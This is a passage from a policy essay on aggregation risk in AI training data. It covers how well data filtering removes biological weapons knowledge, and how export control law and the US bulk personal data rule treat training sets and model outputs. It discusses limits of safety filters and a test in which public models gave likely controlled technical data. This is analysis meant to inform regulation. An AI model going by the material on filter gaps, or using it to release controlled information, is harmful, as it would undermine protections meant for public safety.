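For viruses, the evidence is more mixed. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* found that scores from sequence-trained models partly predict whether a mutated virus is viable, but are less useful for a more complex property. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* found that ESM-2 gives useful predictions about one virus, although its training data already included the protein being studied. Neither study tested a model trained without viral sequences.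 Their results suggest that withholding measurements while leaving sequences public would remove only part of what a model can learn. They are also consistent with the finding that removing the sequences as well substantially weakens the model.

Functional data on other organisms also helps a little. When Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about viral proteins improved, but an unfiltered model with the same extra training still made better predictions.

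A language model can also get around a filter by reading the missing information when it needs it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They had learned from harmless text how to read and use a technical passage, and lacked only the facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model with a search tool could find such facts by itself, which limits what filtering can guarantee.

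The abstracts contained the answers, so this is less alarming than it may sound. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without the model's help. The model would add more if it could combine twenty harmless documents into a conclusion that none of them states, but the experiment did not test this.

### Removing a category and removing dangerous items

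At the scales tested, harmless material did not make up for the missing data, which counts against the strong aggregation claim. The language models trained on filtered data did not learn the answers to the weapons questions from the remaining 92% of the corpus, and Evo 2 did not learn how human viruses behave from trillions of letters of other DNA.

However, most of these experiments removed a whole category of data, including many items that look harmless on their own. In the final phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the stronger filter discarded thousands of documents that had passed automated review. The Evo 2 exclusion included viruses that infect only plants or fungi. An official asked to approve the genome of a virus that makes tomato leaves curl would have no reason to refuse, but the developers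 removed such genomes because of what a model might learn from the whole group.

So the results that count against the strong claim also support a weaker one, that a model can gain a capability from many related items that a reviewer would pass individually. Anthropic's filter came closest to judging documents one at a time, and it left most of the measured knowledge in place. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams used different models, data and questions. A proper test would train three otherwise identical models: one on everything, one without the items that a reviewer would reject individually, and one without the whole category. If the second model performed like the first and the third did much worse, item-by-item review would have failed because the items it passed were together enough to produce the capability.

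WMDP-Bio's questions also favour exclusion because they mostly test facts, and a fact usually appears in particular documents that someone can remove. A skill that nobody has written down, such as guessing a stranger's home town from small cues, might survive the removal of any category of documents narrow enough to be practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere, since it needs no precise knowledge.

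*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering seems less durable when it targets niche scientific topics than when it targets entire fields. It lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that passes a filter.

Model size is the other large uncertainty. The best commercial models are far more capable than any language model in these experiments. Filtering became more effective as models grew within the range tested, but a model that learns more from each document could also learn more from whatever a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filters for quality rather than danger, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, larger models could eventually learn what the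 filter was meant to remove from a few fragments it missed, and filtering would then become less effective as models grow.

A filter also depends on someone knowing which category to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly overlap in their experiments, but some text improves a capability without containing any of the relevant knowledge. A filter looking for documents about weapons, for example, would probably have kept the toxicity measurements that helped Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software propose chemical warfare agents.

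## How export control law classifies a training set

An official who wants to stop a company from exporting a dataset has to show that the data meets definitions that regulators wrote with blueprints, manuals and machine parts in mind. Those definitions depend mostly on what the information is for and whether it is already public, and hardly at all on what a model might learn from it.

The legal test comes down to four questions:

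1. Is the data "technology" (the EAR's term) or "technical data" (ITAR's term)?
2. Is it "required" for an item on a control list or, if it is software, "specially designed" for one?
3. Is it already published, in the public domain or the result of basic research?
4. If it has passed so far, does a rule about its end use or end user catch it anyway?

Suppose an American company wants to send two datasets to a partner abroad. One contains a million engineering papers on antennas, signal processing and materials that the company collected from journals and open websites. The other contains 400,000 echoes recorded with the radar of a guided missile that is still in development. Analysts have labelled each echo with the type of aircraft that produced it, so the company can train software to recognise the missile's targets.

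### Whether a dataset is technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR, defines technology as "information necessary for" activities such as the development, production, use or repair of an item. The information can take any form, including tables, formulae, models and electronic media. ITAR's equivalent is technical data, which § 120.33 of the regulations defines as information "required for the design, development, production" or operation of defence articles, among other activities.

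Neither definition exempts datasets. In an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann (2026) concludes that technical data could conceivably include training data, algorithms and trained models. Software is a separate category, which the EAR defines as a collection of programs. A table of measurements doesn't meet that definition, but the program that the company trains on its radar returns could.

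Most of the papers would probably not count as technology for any particular item. An engineer designing an antenna has to know how antennas work, but could learn this from any of several thousand papers, so no single paper is necessary. ITAR also excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools". Some papers will describe a device in enough detail to count as technology, and the company would have to answer the remaining questions for each of those.

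The radar returns are harder to replace because an echo depends partly on the radar that recorded it. A developer who wants this missile to recognise aircraft needs returns from the missile's own radar or a very similar one. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns exporters that a dataset may be technical data if it reflects the performance of a system on the US Munitions List (ITAR's list of defence articles) or encodes targeting parameters. The classification depends on what the data reveals, not on the file type.

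### What "required" means

Most technology needs no licence for most destinations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the specific controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of an item on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of sensitive products. The regulations define required technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

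The Bureau of Industry and Security explains this with an example. Suppose product X needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or above. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E allows 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are then required technology.

This is a small case of aggregation, because the manufacturer needs all five technologies to make the controlled product. The rule can deal with it because D and E stand out from the others. But suppose there were ten technologies that each added 50 MHz, so that any seven gave 350 MHz and any eight gave 400. None of the ten would contribute more than the rest to crossing the threshold, and the official example doesn't show how to choose among them. A regulator could call all ten required, but would then be controlling technologies that people also use in ordinary products. The Atomic Energy Commission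 had the same difficulty with its shipping records, and the problem is likely to be worse in a corpus of a million documents that mostly cover overlapping material.

Nearly all of the papers therefore pass this test. A method that improves both weather radars and missile radars is not peculiarly responsible for what the missile can do. An unusual paper might, like D and E, describe the one technique that takes a device over a listed threshold. It would fail the test and need the exclusion for published information to stay uncontrolled.

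The radar returns may well be controlled, even though no single echo matters much. Some entries on the control list give no performance figure, and a note to the definition explains how to read them. Under that note, any technology peculiar to making a military aircraft "for military use" counts, "regardless of significance". If officials read ITAR in a similar way, each of the 400,000 returns could be controlled because it relates to developing this missile. Export control law could then cover a large collection of individually trivial records if they all relate to one listed product.

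The company could still argue that its data is less specialized than it looks. If a civilian air traffic radar would have recorded much the same echoes, and the labels only separate airliners from light aircraft, the data might be just as useful to an airport.

### What "specially designed" means

The EAR has a separate test for software, which counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a listed item's performance or functions, or if it is for use in or with a listed item. Several exemptions release software that meets this test, including one for software developed for general purposes, with "no 'knowledge' for use in or with a particular commodity". The developer must be able to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans.

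The regulations illustrate the "specially designed" test with a garage door opener. One list entry covers electrical devices specially designed to set off explosives. Someone could use the opener to signal an explosive charge, but its designers gave it only the range and encoding a garage door needs, so it is not specially designed for explosives.

By the same reasoning, software is not specially designed for a weapon just because someone could use it to make one. This rule is sensible for garage doors, but it excludes much of what worries people about AI. For example, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals developed its software to find medicines, but the software could also propose chemical warfare agents.

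Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a law firm's guide, found no entry on the Commerce Control List that broadly covered general-purpose AI software. It did find dozens that might cover software for a particular application, such as a system for steering certain unmanned submarines. The missile's recognition program would count as software for a particular application because the company developed it for a specific weapon, as its own contracts would show.

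### Labels as evidence of purpose

Someone looking at a dataset may not know who ordered it or why. Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose in how developers prepared the data. Developers usually have to select and label raw data, discard some of it and add variations before it is useful for training. Each decision reflects what they want the model to do, so the dataset shows a "growing degree of intentionality" as they prepare it. Basic learning algorithms, by contrast, have so many uses that they would rarely count as required for a listed item.

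This works well for the radar returns, because when an echo from a missile's radar is labelled with the name of a fighter aircraft, there is little doubt about the data's purpose. Brockmann adds that many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which makes classification easier.

According to Steptoe, AI companies often employ people outside the United States to label their data, so the data leaves the country before it has the labels that would show what it is for. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The missile company would therefore need to classify its returns before labelling begins, when it has less evidence, and perhaps again afterwards.

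Labels are much less helpful in classifying the kind of corpus that creates the greatest aggregation risk. Brockmann makes an exception for learning methods that use large amounts of unlabelled data, which include the first stage of training a language model. A developer does choose which web pages to include, but choosing them for clear and varied writing does not connect the corpus to missiles.

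Even careful labels can mislead an official about how a dataset will be used. The labels in a database of toxicity measurements would correctly suggest that its creators intended it for safety research, but someone training a model on it could have a different purpose.

Brockmann accepts that export controls do not cover general datasets. Some companies sell data and models for a wide range of uses, and arms makers can build them into sensitive systems. He does not recommend controlling every transfer of such data and models, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and commercial trade. He suggests instead that governments could explain when they consider training data to be "required". They could also add control list entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make the related data easier to classify.

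These changes would help an exporter who is unsure about a specialised dataset. They would make little difference to the million papers, because a new list entry would still cover only data with a recognisable connection to the listed technology.

### The exclusion for published information

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* takes unclassified technology outside the EAR if someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, open conferences, unrestricted subscriptions and public websites all qualify. So does submitting a "computer-readable dataset" to a journal with the intention that it will become public if the journal accepts it.

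ITAR's "public domain" is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list, which includes bookshops, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States but doesn't mention websites. Unlimited release in any other form counts only after the responsible government agency has approved it. Basic and applied research at American universities qualifies if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results, but not if the university has accepted restrictions on publishing them.

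The EAR excludes the papers because the public can already read them. Under ITAR, the company would have to be more careful with papers that appeared only on somebody's personal website. That care is needed only for the few that might be technical data for a defence article, since ITAR doesn't control the others.

The EAR and ITAR exclude published information, and their text gives an official no reason to treat a million published papers differently from one. Neither the EAR's section on published information nor ITAR's definition of public domain removes the exclusion when a collection reveals more than any paper in it, although the executive order on secrecy has a rule of this kind for compilations. The two provisions also don't mention quantity, whereas the US restrictions on bulk personal data begin to apply at set numbers of people or devices.

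Reviewing the dataset as a whole would therefore not be enough to fix the problem, because current law would probably clear a corpus of published text as well as every item in it. An official could read all million papers, suspect that a model trained on them would learn something dangerous, and still find that the data is public and not peculiar to any listed product.

The company would have to separately classify anything it adds. If a missile engineer picked the 200 papers most useful for building a seeker and wrote notes on how to combine them, the notes would be new, unpublished information. A real corpus may also contain documents that should never have been public. Steptoe warns that AI training data can include controlled material, depending on its source. The imagined set passes easily partly because every paper in it is assumed to be legitimate.

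The EAR's exclusion for published information has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, as do certain files that are ready to run on a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. Regulators have been willing, then, to control information that is already on the internet. But they could describe the gun files exactly, and each file is dangerous on its own. To write a similar exception for training data, they would need to describe a dangerous dataset in terms that an exporter could apply.

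The exclusion does not cover the radar returns, because the company has kept them private. Posting them online without permission would not exempt them from ITAR either, because unlimited release counts under ITAR only if the agency has approved it.

### Rules about end uses and end users

A dataset that has passed every test so far may still need a licence because of what the recipient will do with it. Three sections of the EAR prohibit unlicensed exports of any American item, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that such "catch-all" rules already give officials a good deal of power over AI.

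An exporter "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly probable, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. Exporters must also resolve any warning signs before they ship. If the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks that a transaction could involve a prohibited use, it can inform the exporter, who then needs a licence even for an item that ordinarily needs none. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government also used a letter to require a licence for any transfer of Anthropic's AI models Mythos and Fable to a foreign person.

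Other rules bar "US persons" from supporting the development of these weapons anywhere in the world. The category includes American citizens and companies and anyone in the United States. According to Weinstein and Wolf, the restriction applies even if all the technology involved is foreign, open source or published. The export rules are narrower, because published information is not subject to the EAR.

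The million papers pass this step if the partner is an ordinary engineering firm. If the partner wrote that it wanted them for a missile programme, the American company could not lawfully help it train a model on them, although the papers would remain free for anyone to read. The radar returns would probably need an ITAR licence already, so the catch-all rules matter less for them. Those rules would matter for a similar dataset that had narrowly qualified as civilian, if the buyer turned out to be a missile maker.

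Weinstein and Wolf's argument counters the criticism that export controls depend only on the item. Officials have also used their powers over US persons quite broadly. In October 2022 they restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China, on the grounds that it could contribute to weapons. Two months later Congress authorised controls on support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service.

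However, the catch-all rules depend on someone knowing or suspecting the harmful use, and aggregation risk includes harms that nobody has foreseen. A company that sends toxicity measurements to a foreign drug maker has no reason to suspect a chemical weapon, and neither does the drug maker. According to Weinstein and Wolf, export controls cannot reach an activity if the people involved neither know of a weapons use nor have received notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the Bureau had already tested a model trained on such data and found something alarming, it could notify the company, but the catch-all rules provide no way to find such a danger.

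### Controlled answers from public documents

The papers may be exempt even though a model trained on them produces information that is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (2025) argues that the exclusions for public information do not always cover what a model writes, for three reasons:

- A model can combine scattered public information, or extrapolate from it, into controlled information that no single source contains.
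- Some of the training data may never have met the legal definitions of published or public domain, especially ITAR's.
- An answer to one user is not available to the public merely because the public can use the model.

The first reason is that information derived from public sources may itself be controlled. Suppose one paper describes a material, another a way of shaping it and a third the temperatures it can withstand. If a model uses them to work out how to make a particular missile part, the instructions may be technical data even though all three papers are in the public domain. The definitions of technology and technical data do not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information.

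Steptoe was more cautious in July 2024. It accepted that a model might, in theory, combine general descriptions into something detailed enough to count as technology, but said it was an open question whether a model that merely combines public data can produce anything "truly new". It also considered whether the Bureau of Industry and Security might treat a new compilation of public data as controlled, even one that a person could have assembled from public sources. Steptoe thought this would go well beyond the agency's existing guidance and be difficult to administer.

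A model's answer could be controlled under two separate legal theories. The first, which is easier to defend, applies when the answer goes beyond everything in print. Nobody has published that answer, so the exclusion for published information doesn't apply on its ordinary meaning. The second applies when the answer only gathers published facts in one place. An official then has to argue that gathering the facts made them controlled, with no compilation rule to rely on. Just Security's argument covers both cases, because it includes turning "previously dispersed public information into structured guidance" as well as going beyond that information.

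The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute. Its researchers worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items were subject to the regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers asked directly and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more.

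The institute describes the test as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and wrong instructions, however confident, would not help anyone make a weapon part. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, which is understandable but prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

The test supports the claim that models can give out controlled information, but the larger problem for aggregation risk is that it doesn't show where the answers came from. A model might have inferred them from harmless papers or memorised a controlled document that someone had wrongly posted online. Steptoe points out that controlled training data makes controlled answers more likely, and that researchers have induced models to repeat their training data word for word. To tell these explanations apart, the developers would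 have to search their corpora for the answers or train a model without the closest sources.

### New weaknesses in cryptography

Events in 2026 have largely removed the doubt about whether models can contribute anything new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems then in use, and Anthropic published both.

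Later findings were more sensitive. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), of 5 December, reports that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. AI did not create these weaknesses, which come from the mathematics behind the methods and were there from the start. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

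Anyone can read Anthropic's description of the July attacks, so the EAR's exclusion for published information covers it. The exclusion cannot cover the methods that the companies are withholding. But the ordinary EAR controls would apply to those methods only if they were required for a listed item, and a mathematical insight doesn't fit easily into a test built around products.

In practice, officials seem to have relied on persuasion. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, but that it is unclear whether all the companies did. The article also describes the National Security Agency's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime". A request can cover knowledge that isn't on any control list, but outsiders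 can't check what standard the officials applied.

The case shows that work with AI models can produce sensitive knowledge that was not previously public, but it is not evidence that any particular dataset is dangerous. The joint statement gives no information about training data, so readers cannot tell from it whether the findings depended on a broad corpus, a few specialised papers or something the models learned after their initial training.

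### Whether wider controls would work

Regulators could close the gap by requiring a licence for any large collection of technical papers. The most obvious objection is that the information is already public, so the partner abroad could download most of the million papers from the same journals and websites. Just Security gives this as a reason for the exclusions, because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research. Quist raises the same objection to classifying compilations. It is more persuasive for text on the internet than for an agency's own files, which the agency can still withhold.

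A prepared dataset saves its recipient the work of collecting the papers, removing duplicates and correcting scanning errors. Withholding it might delay a small organisation but would hardly delay a state or a large company. The radar returns are different because no one else has them, and a rival would need a similar missile radar to make its own.

Controls on data sent electronically are also hard to enforce. Brockmann notes that transfers of training data are almost always electronic and are much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods. Investigators may need special audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

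A related objection is that restricting an American model or its training data mostly harms American companies if a Chinese model gives the same answers. The EAR allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to relax a control when comparable items are available abroad. Just Security points out that officials apply this provision to specific items, case by case, and that it was not designed for foreign models that can generate controlled information in many fields at once.

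How much an export control achieves depends on what foreign models can do. It might delay rivals if they cannot yet match what it covers, but would achieve almost nothing if they already offer it. Just Security recommends that the government consider comparable foreign models when deciding which model answers threaten national security. For a training set, officials would also have to consider whether a foreign developer could gather equivalent data, which is usually possible when the data consists of published papers.

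The reverse problem arises if the American company lawfully sends the papers to its foreign partner, which then trains and runs a model on its own servers. According to Steptoe, the answers of a model operated entirely outside the United States, with no controlled American data in its training, may not be subject to the EAR. If so, American export controls would not apply to the public papers or to the answers the model produced abroad.

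The First Amendment limits how far Congress or an agency could go in response. It makes it very hard to impose a prior restraint, an order that stops people from communicating something before they have done so. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting the open release of models would be one too, although the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves. A licence requirement for sharing published papers would restrict text that people wrote for others to read, so it would probably be harder to defend than a control on weights. Restricting the radar returns raises less difficulty, since a private transfer of measurements for a weapon has little to do with public debate.

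Weinstein and Wolf argue that the rules on US persons avoid the problem of prior restraint because they restrict what someone does to help a weapons programme, not the information itself. On this view, the government could forbid an American engineer to train a model on public papers for a foreign missile maker. The missile maker could still download the papers and train the model itself.

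## Rules that count records: the US restrictions on bulk data

Under export control law, the size of a dataset hardly affects whether its owner needs a licence. Size matters much more under the Data Security Program, a Justice Department rule on personal data that took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule prohibits an American company from selling Americans' health records to a Chinese buyer only if the records cover more than 10,000 people.

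In February 2024, President Biden used Executive Order 14117 to direct the Justice Department to write the rule. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), limits access by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by "covered persons". Covered persons include companies that are based in those countries or have at least half their ownership there, and people who mainly live there.

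The rule prohibits Americans from selling or licensing bulk personal data to these buyers. A covered person may still get access to data by working for an American company, supplying it with services or investing in it, if the company follows federal security requirements such as encrypting or masking the data. This exception does not apply to bulk genomic data or similar data on human biology.

### The thresholds

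Each type of data has its own bulk threshold, which is lower for data that the Justice Department considers more sensitive. The table lists every threshold, along with the ranges suggested in the department's *Provisions Regarding Access to Americans' Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), an early notice issued for comment.

| Type of data | The rule applies above | Range considered in March 2024 |
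|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | 100 to 1,000 |
| Data on human proteins, gene activity and chemical changes to DNA | 1,000 people | None proposed |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | 1,000 people | 100 to 10,000 |
| Location data precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices | 100 to 10,000 |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
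| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. For example, a company could sell health records on 5,000 Americans, but if it added face scans of the same people, the biometric threshold of 1,000 would apply and the rule would prohibit the sale.

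The rule also adds up transactions between the same seller and the same buyer over twelve months. Suppose an American company deals with a Chinese insurer as follows:

1. On 1 March it sells the insurer health records on 9,800 Americans. This is below the threshold, so the sale is lawful.
2. On 1 October it offers the insurer records on 300 other Americans. The total for the preceding twelve months would be 10,100, so the rule prohibits this sale, although it is much smaller than the one in March.

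In October the company could still have sold records on 200 new people. If it waits until the March sale is more than a year old, its count starts again from zero. Another American company could also sell the insurer 9,800 records, because the rule counts each pair of seller and buyer separately. It also counts a parent company and its subsidiary separately, but splitting records between them to stay under the threshold would break a ban on evasion.

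In explaining its final rule, the Department of Justice (2025) argued against raising the thresholds by noting that if 50 American sellers each gave one buyer the genomes of 99 people, the buyer would have nearly 5,000. The example also shows that the present thresholds don't limit how much one buyer can collect from different sellers. This is a serious weakness if the concern is AI training, because developers usually gather a corpus from many sources.

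The rule covers data even after names are removed, because a buyer may still be able to identify the people in it. If a hospital sold a file like the one Sweeney matched with the voter list, the rule would apply if the file covered more than 10,000 patients. The rule also covers encrypted data. In one of its examples, a cloud company stores a clinic's encrypted genomic data and hires computer staff in a country of concern. The rule prohibits the hiring if those staff can access the encrypted files.

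Several commenters wanted an exemption for data that meets recognised standards for hiding identities. The Department refused, saying that some methods are too weak and that companies can already use the strong ones to meet the security requirements for employment, service and investment agreements. No method is strong enough to permit an outright sale of the data.

The rule also has a provision much like classification by compilation. A list of device addresses alone is not covered. But if a buyer asks for the addresses of devices that have used the Wi-Fi of a fast-food restaurant in a particular government building, the list becomes a set of linked personal identifiers, because the request links each device to a sensitive place. The seller does not have to consider what the buyer might get from unrelated sellers, which makes the rule far easier to apply than mosaic theory but leaves out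 the sort of linking that an intelligence service would probably do.

Two kinds of data have no threshold: locations inside listed government sites, and personal data that the seller markets as being about government employees. The Department chose a test based on marketing so that companies would not have to find out which of their customers work for the government, which would create a list that spies would want. But a seller who doesn't market the records that way can sell them up to the ordinary threshold.

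### Licensing a model trained on covered data

The order finds that bulk personal data can "fuel the creation and refinement of artificial intelligence", a concern about training (quoted in Ibrahim Dagher, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, 2026). In its early notice, the Department of Justice added a concern about searching records. It said that AI tools help hostile governments by "recognizing patterns across multiple, unrelated datasets", which can expose a person's government connections that no single database shows.

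Several examples in the Code of Federal Regulations involve AI, and three of them concern selling data to train a model or licensing a trained one:

- An American company collects location data from self-driving cars and sells it to its parent in a country of concern, which wants to develop AI. The rule prohibits the sale.
- An American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses it worldwide, including to its parent in a country of concern. The chatbot can reproduce the health data if prompted. The rule prohibits the licence, because the company knew or should have known this.
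- An online gambling company trains an algorithm on personal identifiers to find impulsive users. A firm with a parent in a country of concern licenses the algorithm in order to extract the identifiers for its parent. The rule prohibits this as evasion.

The rule applies to the chatbot and the gambling algorithm only because someone could extract the original records from them. In its explanation of the final rule, the Department of Justice confirmed that licensing a model that cannot reveal its training data is not a violation, and that access to an algorithm trained on bulk personal data is not "by itself" access to that data.

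A model could therefore learn something dangerous from the records of a million patients and still fall outside the rule, as long as it could not reproduce those records. Differential privacy, which hides individual records but not the patterns they share, would help the developer show that the model meets this condition.

In the proposed rule, the Department of Justice (2024) noted that a model might offer insights into whom to target for espionage that nobody could observe in the underlying data. This is close to a description of a latent fact. The Department shared the concern but thought that other authorities, such as export controls, were "more appropriate in the first instance". However, export controls mostly cover information connected with listed products, and an insight about whom to target has no obvious connection to any of them.

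### What the thresholds measure

In its early notice, the Department of Justice planned to set the thresholds by considering both a dataset's value to a human analyst and how easily a computer could process it. Value to an analyst included how many people the dataset describes and how hard it is to obtain, while ease of processing included the number of data points and how much preparation they need. The number of data points is highly relevant to training an AI model, but the final thresholds count only people or devices.

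The thresholds are rough judgements, not calculated points at which the danger begins. The Department of Justice said that it could reliably distinguish only orders of magnitude, such as 1,000 from 10,000, and that anything finer would be "too speculative". It had asked the public for evidence and followed up with individual commenters, but received nothing to support different figures.

The Department argues for keeping the thresholds low mostly on the basis of how many people a sale would expose. It warned that if the threshold for personal identifiers were one million, a hostile government could buy the passport and Social Security numbers of everyone in San Francisco from one company, then get the same data on other cities from other companies. That is a good reason to base a limit on the number of people, but it has little to do with what a model could learn.

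A model can learn more from a location file that covers fewer phones. The rule covers a file giving one position for each of 1,001 phones, from which a model could learn almost nothing, but not a file giving the hourly positions of 900 phones for a year. The second file contains 900 × 8,760 = 7,884,000 data points, from which a model could learn a good deal about how people commute, shop and travel. Most of the 900 owners would also be easy to single out, like the people in de Montjoye and colleagues' phone study.

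A small number of devices can matter for security too. The Department describes how journalists bought phone data from an American broker and found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The rule's threshold would probably cover a sale of the broker's whole dataset if enough of the phones belonged to Americans, but the Büchel data alone would fall far below it. The special rule for listed government sites may not cover the base either, because the sites the Department added in the final rule are all in the United States and its territories.

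The Department's one argument about learning was that a small sample can reveal facts about a much larger population. This is correct, and it suggests that the thresholds do little to prevent a model from learning common patterns. A random sample of 1,000 people is normally enough to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points, and 10,000 people are enough to get within 1 point. Records for sale are seldom a random sample, but a dataset just under the threshold would still show many general facts about Americans' health.

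The health threshold does restrict some learning about rare patterns, although the Department did not design it for that purpose. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 people will contain about one case, which is too few for a model to learn much about the disease. How much the threshold restricts learning will change as training methods improve. One commenter suggested that discoveries from AI models could make fixed thresholds out of date. The Department replied that it would monitor the technology and could change the numbers by writing a new rule.

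### Data that does not relate to individuals

The rule sets no threshold for most of the data discussed in connection with dangerous capabilities. Section 202.249 of the Code of Federal Regulations excludes "public or nonpublic data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets, as well as personal data that is lawfully available to the public. The million engineering papers, the 400,000 radar echoes and toxicity measurements of chemicals would be outside the rule in any quantity. The rule also excludes data on viruses and other pathogens when it is part of a human biological dataset, a change that one commenter supported as important for public health.

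Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposed in September 2026 that the government extend the program to cover AI training data. His main concern is data that American vendors make to order. AI developers once relied largely on text from the internet, but they now also pay for simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and a program marks its attempts. For one set of tests, the vendor Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building imaginary firms with their own files and software. The professionals had an average of nearly 13 years' experience. A realistic copy of an office messaging system costs about $300,000.

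Under Dagher's proposal, the president would declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency, and the Justice Department would write a new rule. It would work as follows:

1. The Department would list the types of data covered, from worked solutions written by experts to simulated workplaces.
2. It would also list Chinese AI developers, and vendors could not sell to them at all.
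3. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data is for. It would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.

Dagher's proposal would apply according to the type of data and the identity of the buyer, with no bulk threshold, so a single simulated workplace would be enough to trigger it.

According to Dagher, the six top Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes a figure of about $500 million to Forbes and notes that it covers data services in general, with no separate estimate for simulated workplaces. Dagher also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote that environments from the vendor Surge "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

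Others soon raised the same concern. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) describes an October report which warned that the sales endanger national security and America's lead in technology. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". Scale AI, another large vendor, has a policy of not selling to Chinese labs. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), it urges other suppliers to the American military to adopt the same policy. Because Scale already follows it, only its competitors would lose revenue.

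The arguments for the proposal are mainly about competitive advantage. Dagher argues that good training data is scarce and expensive, that buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, and that American firms should not subsidise Chinese progress. Fenkell argues that the sales narrow the American lead. Both arguments would hold even if the data gave a model no dangerous capabilities, whether from single items or from many combined. Training on data about imaginary consulting firms, for example, could make a Chinese model better at consulting, and so more competitive, without helping anyone build a weapon.

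The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, the Chinese company that made GLM-4.6, can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. If thousands of ordinary programming exercises from American vendors gave the model this ability, selling them would be a clear example of aggregation risk. Showing this would require training a similar model without the purchased data and comparing the two. SemiAnalysis's comment about an earlier Zhipu model is not enough to show it.

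### Costs, research, substitutes and speech

One commenter on the personal data rule complained that large financial institutions would easily reach the threshold of 10,000 people and then have to review every transaction. A bank that made two transfers a month, each covering 450 new people, would cross the threshold at the 23rd transfer. The Department of Justice replied that the commenter had given no evidence of the burden, and that an exemption for financial services probably covers most of these transfers. But it acknowledged that it knew of no reliable data on how the choice of threshold would affect compliance costs, so it did not establish that the cost is small, though it may be.

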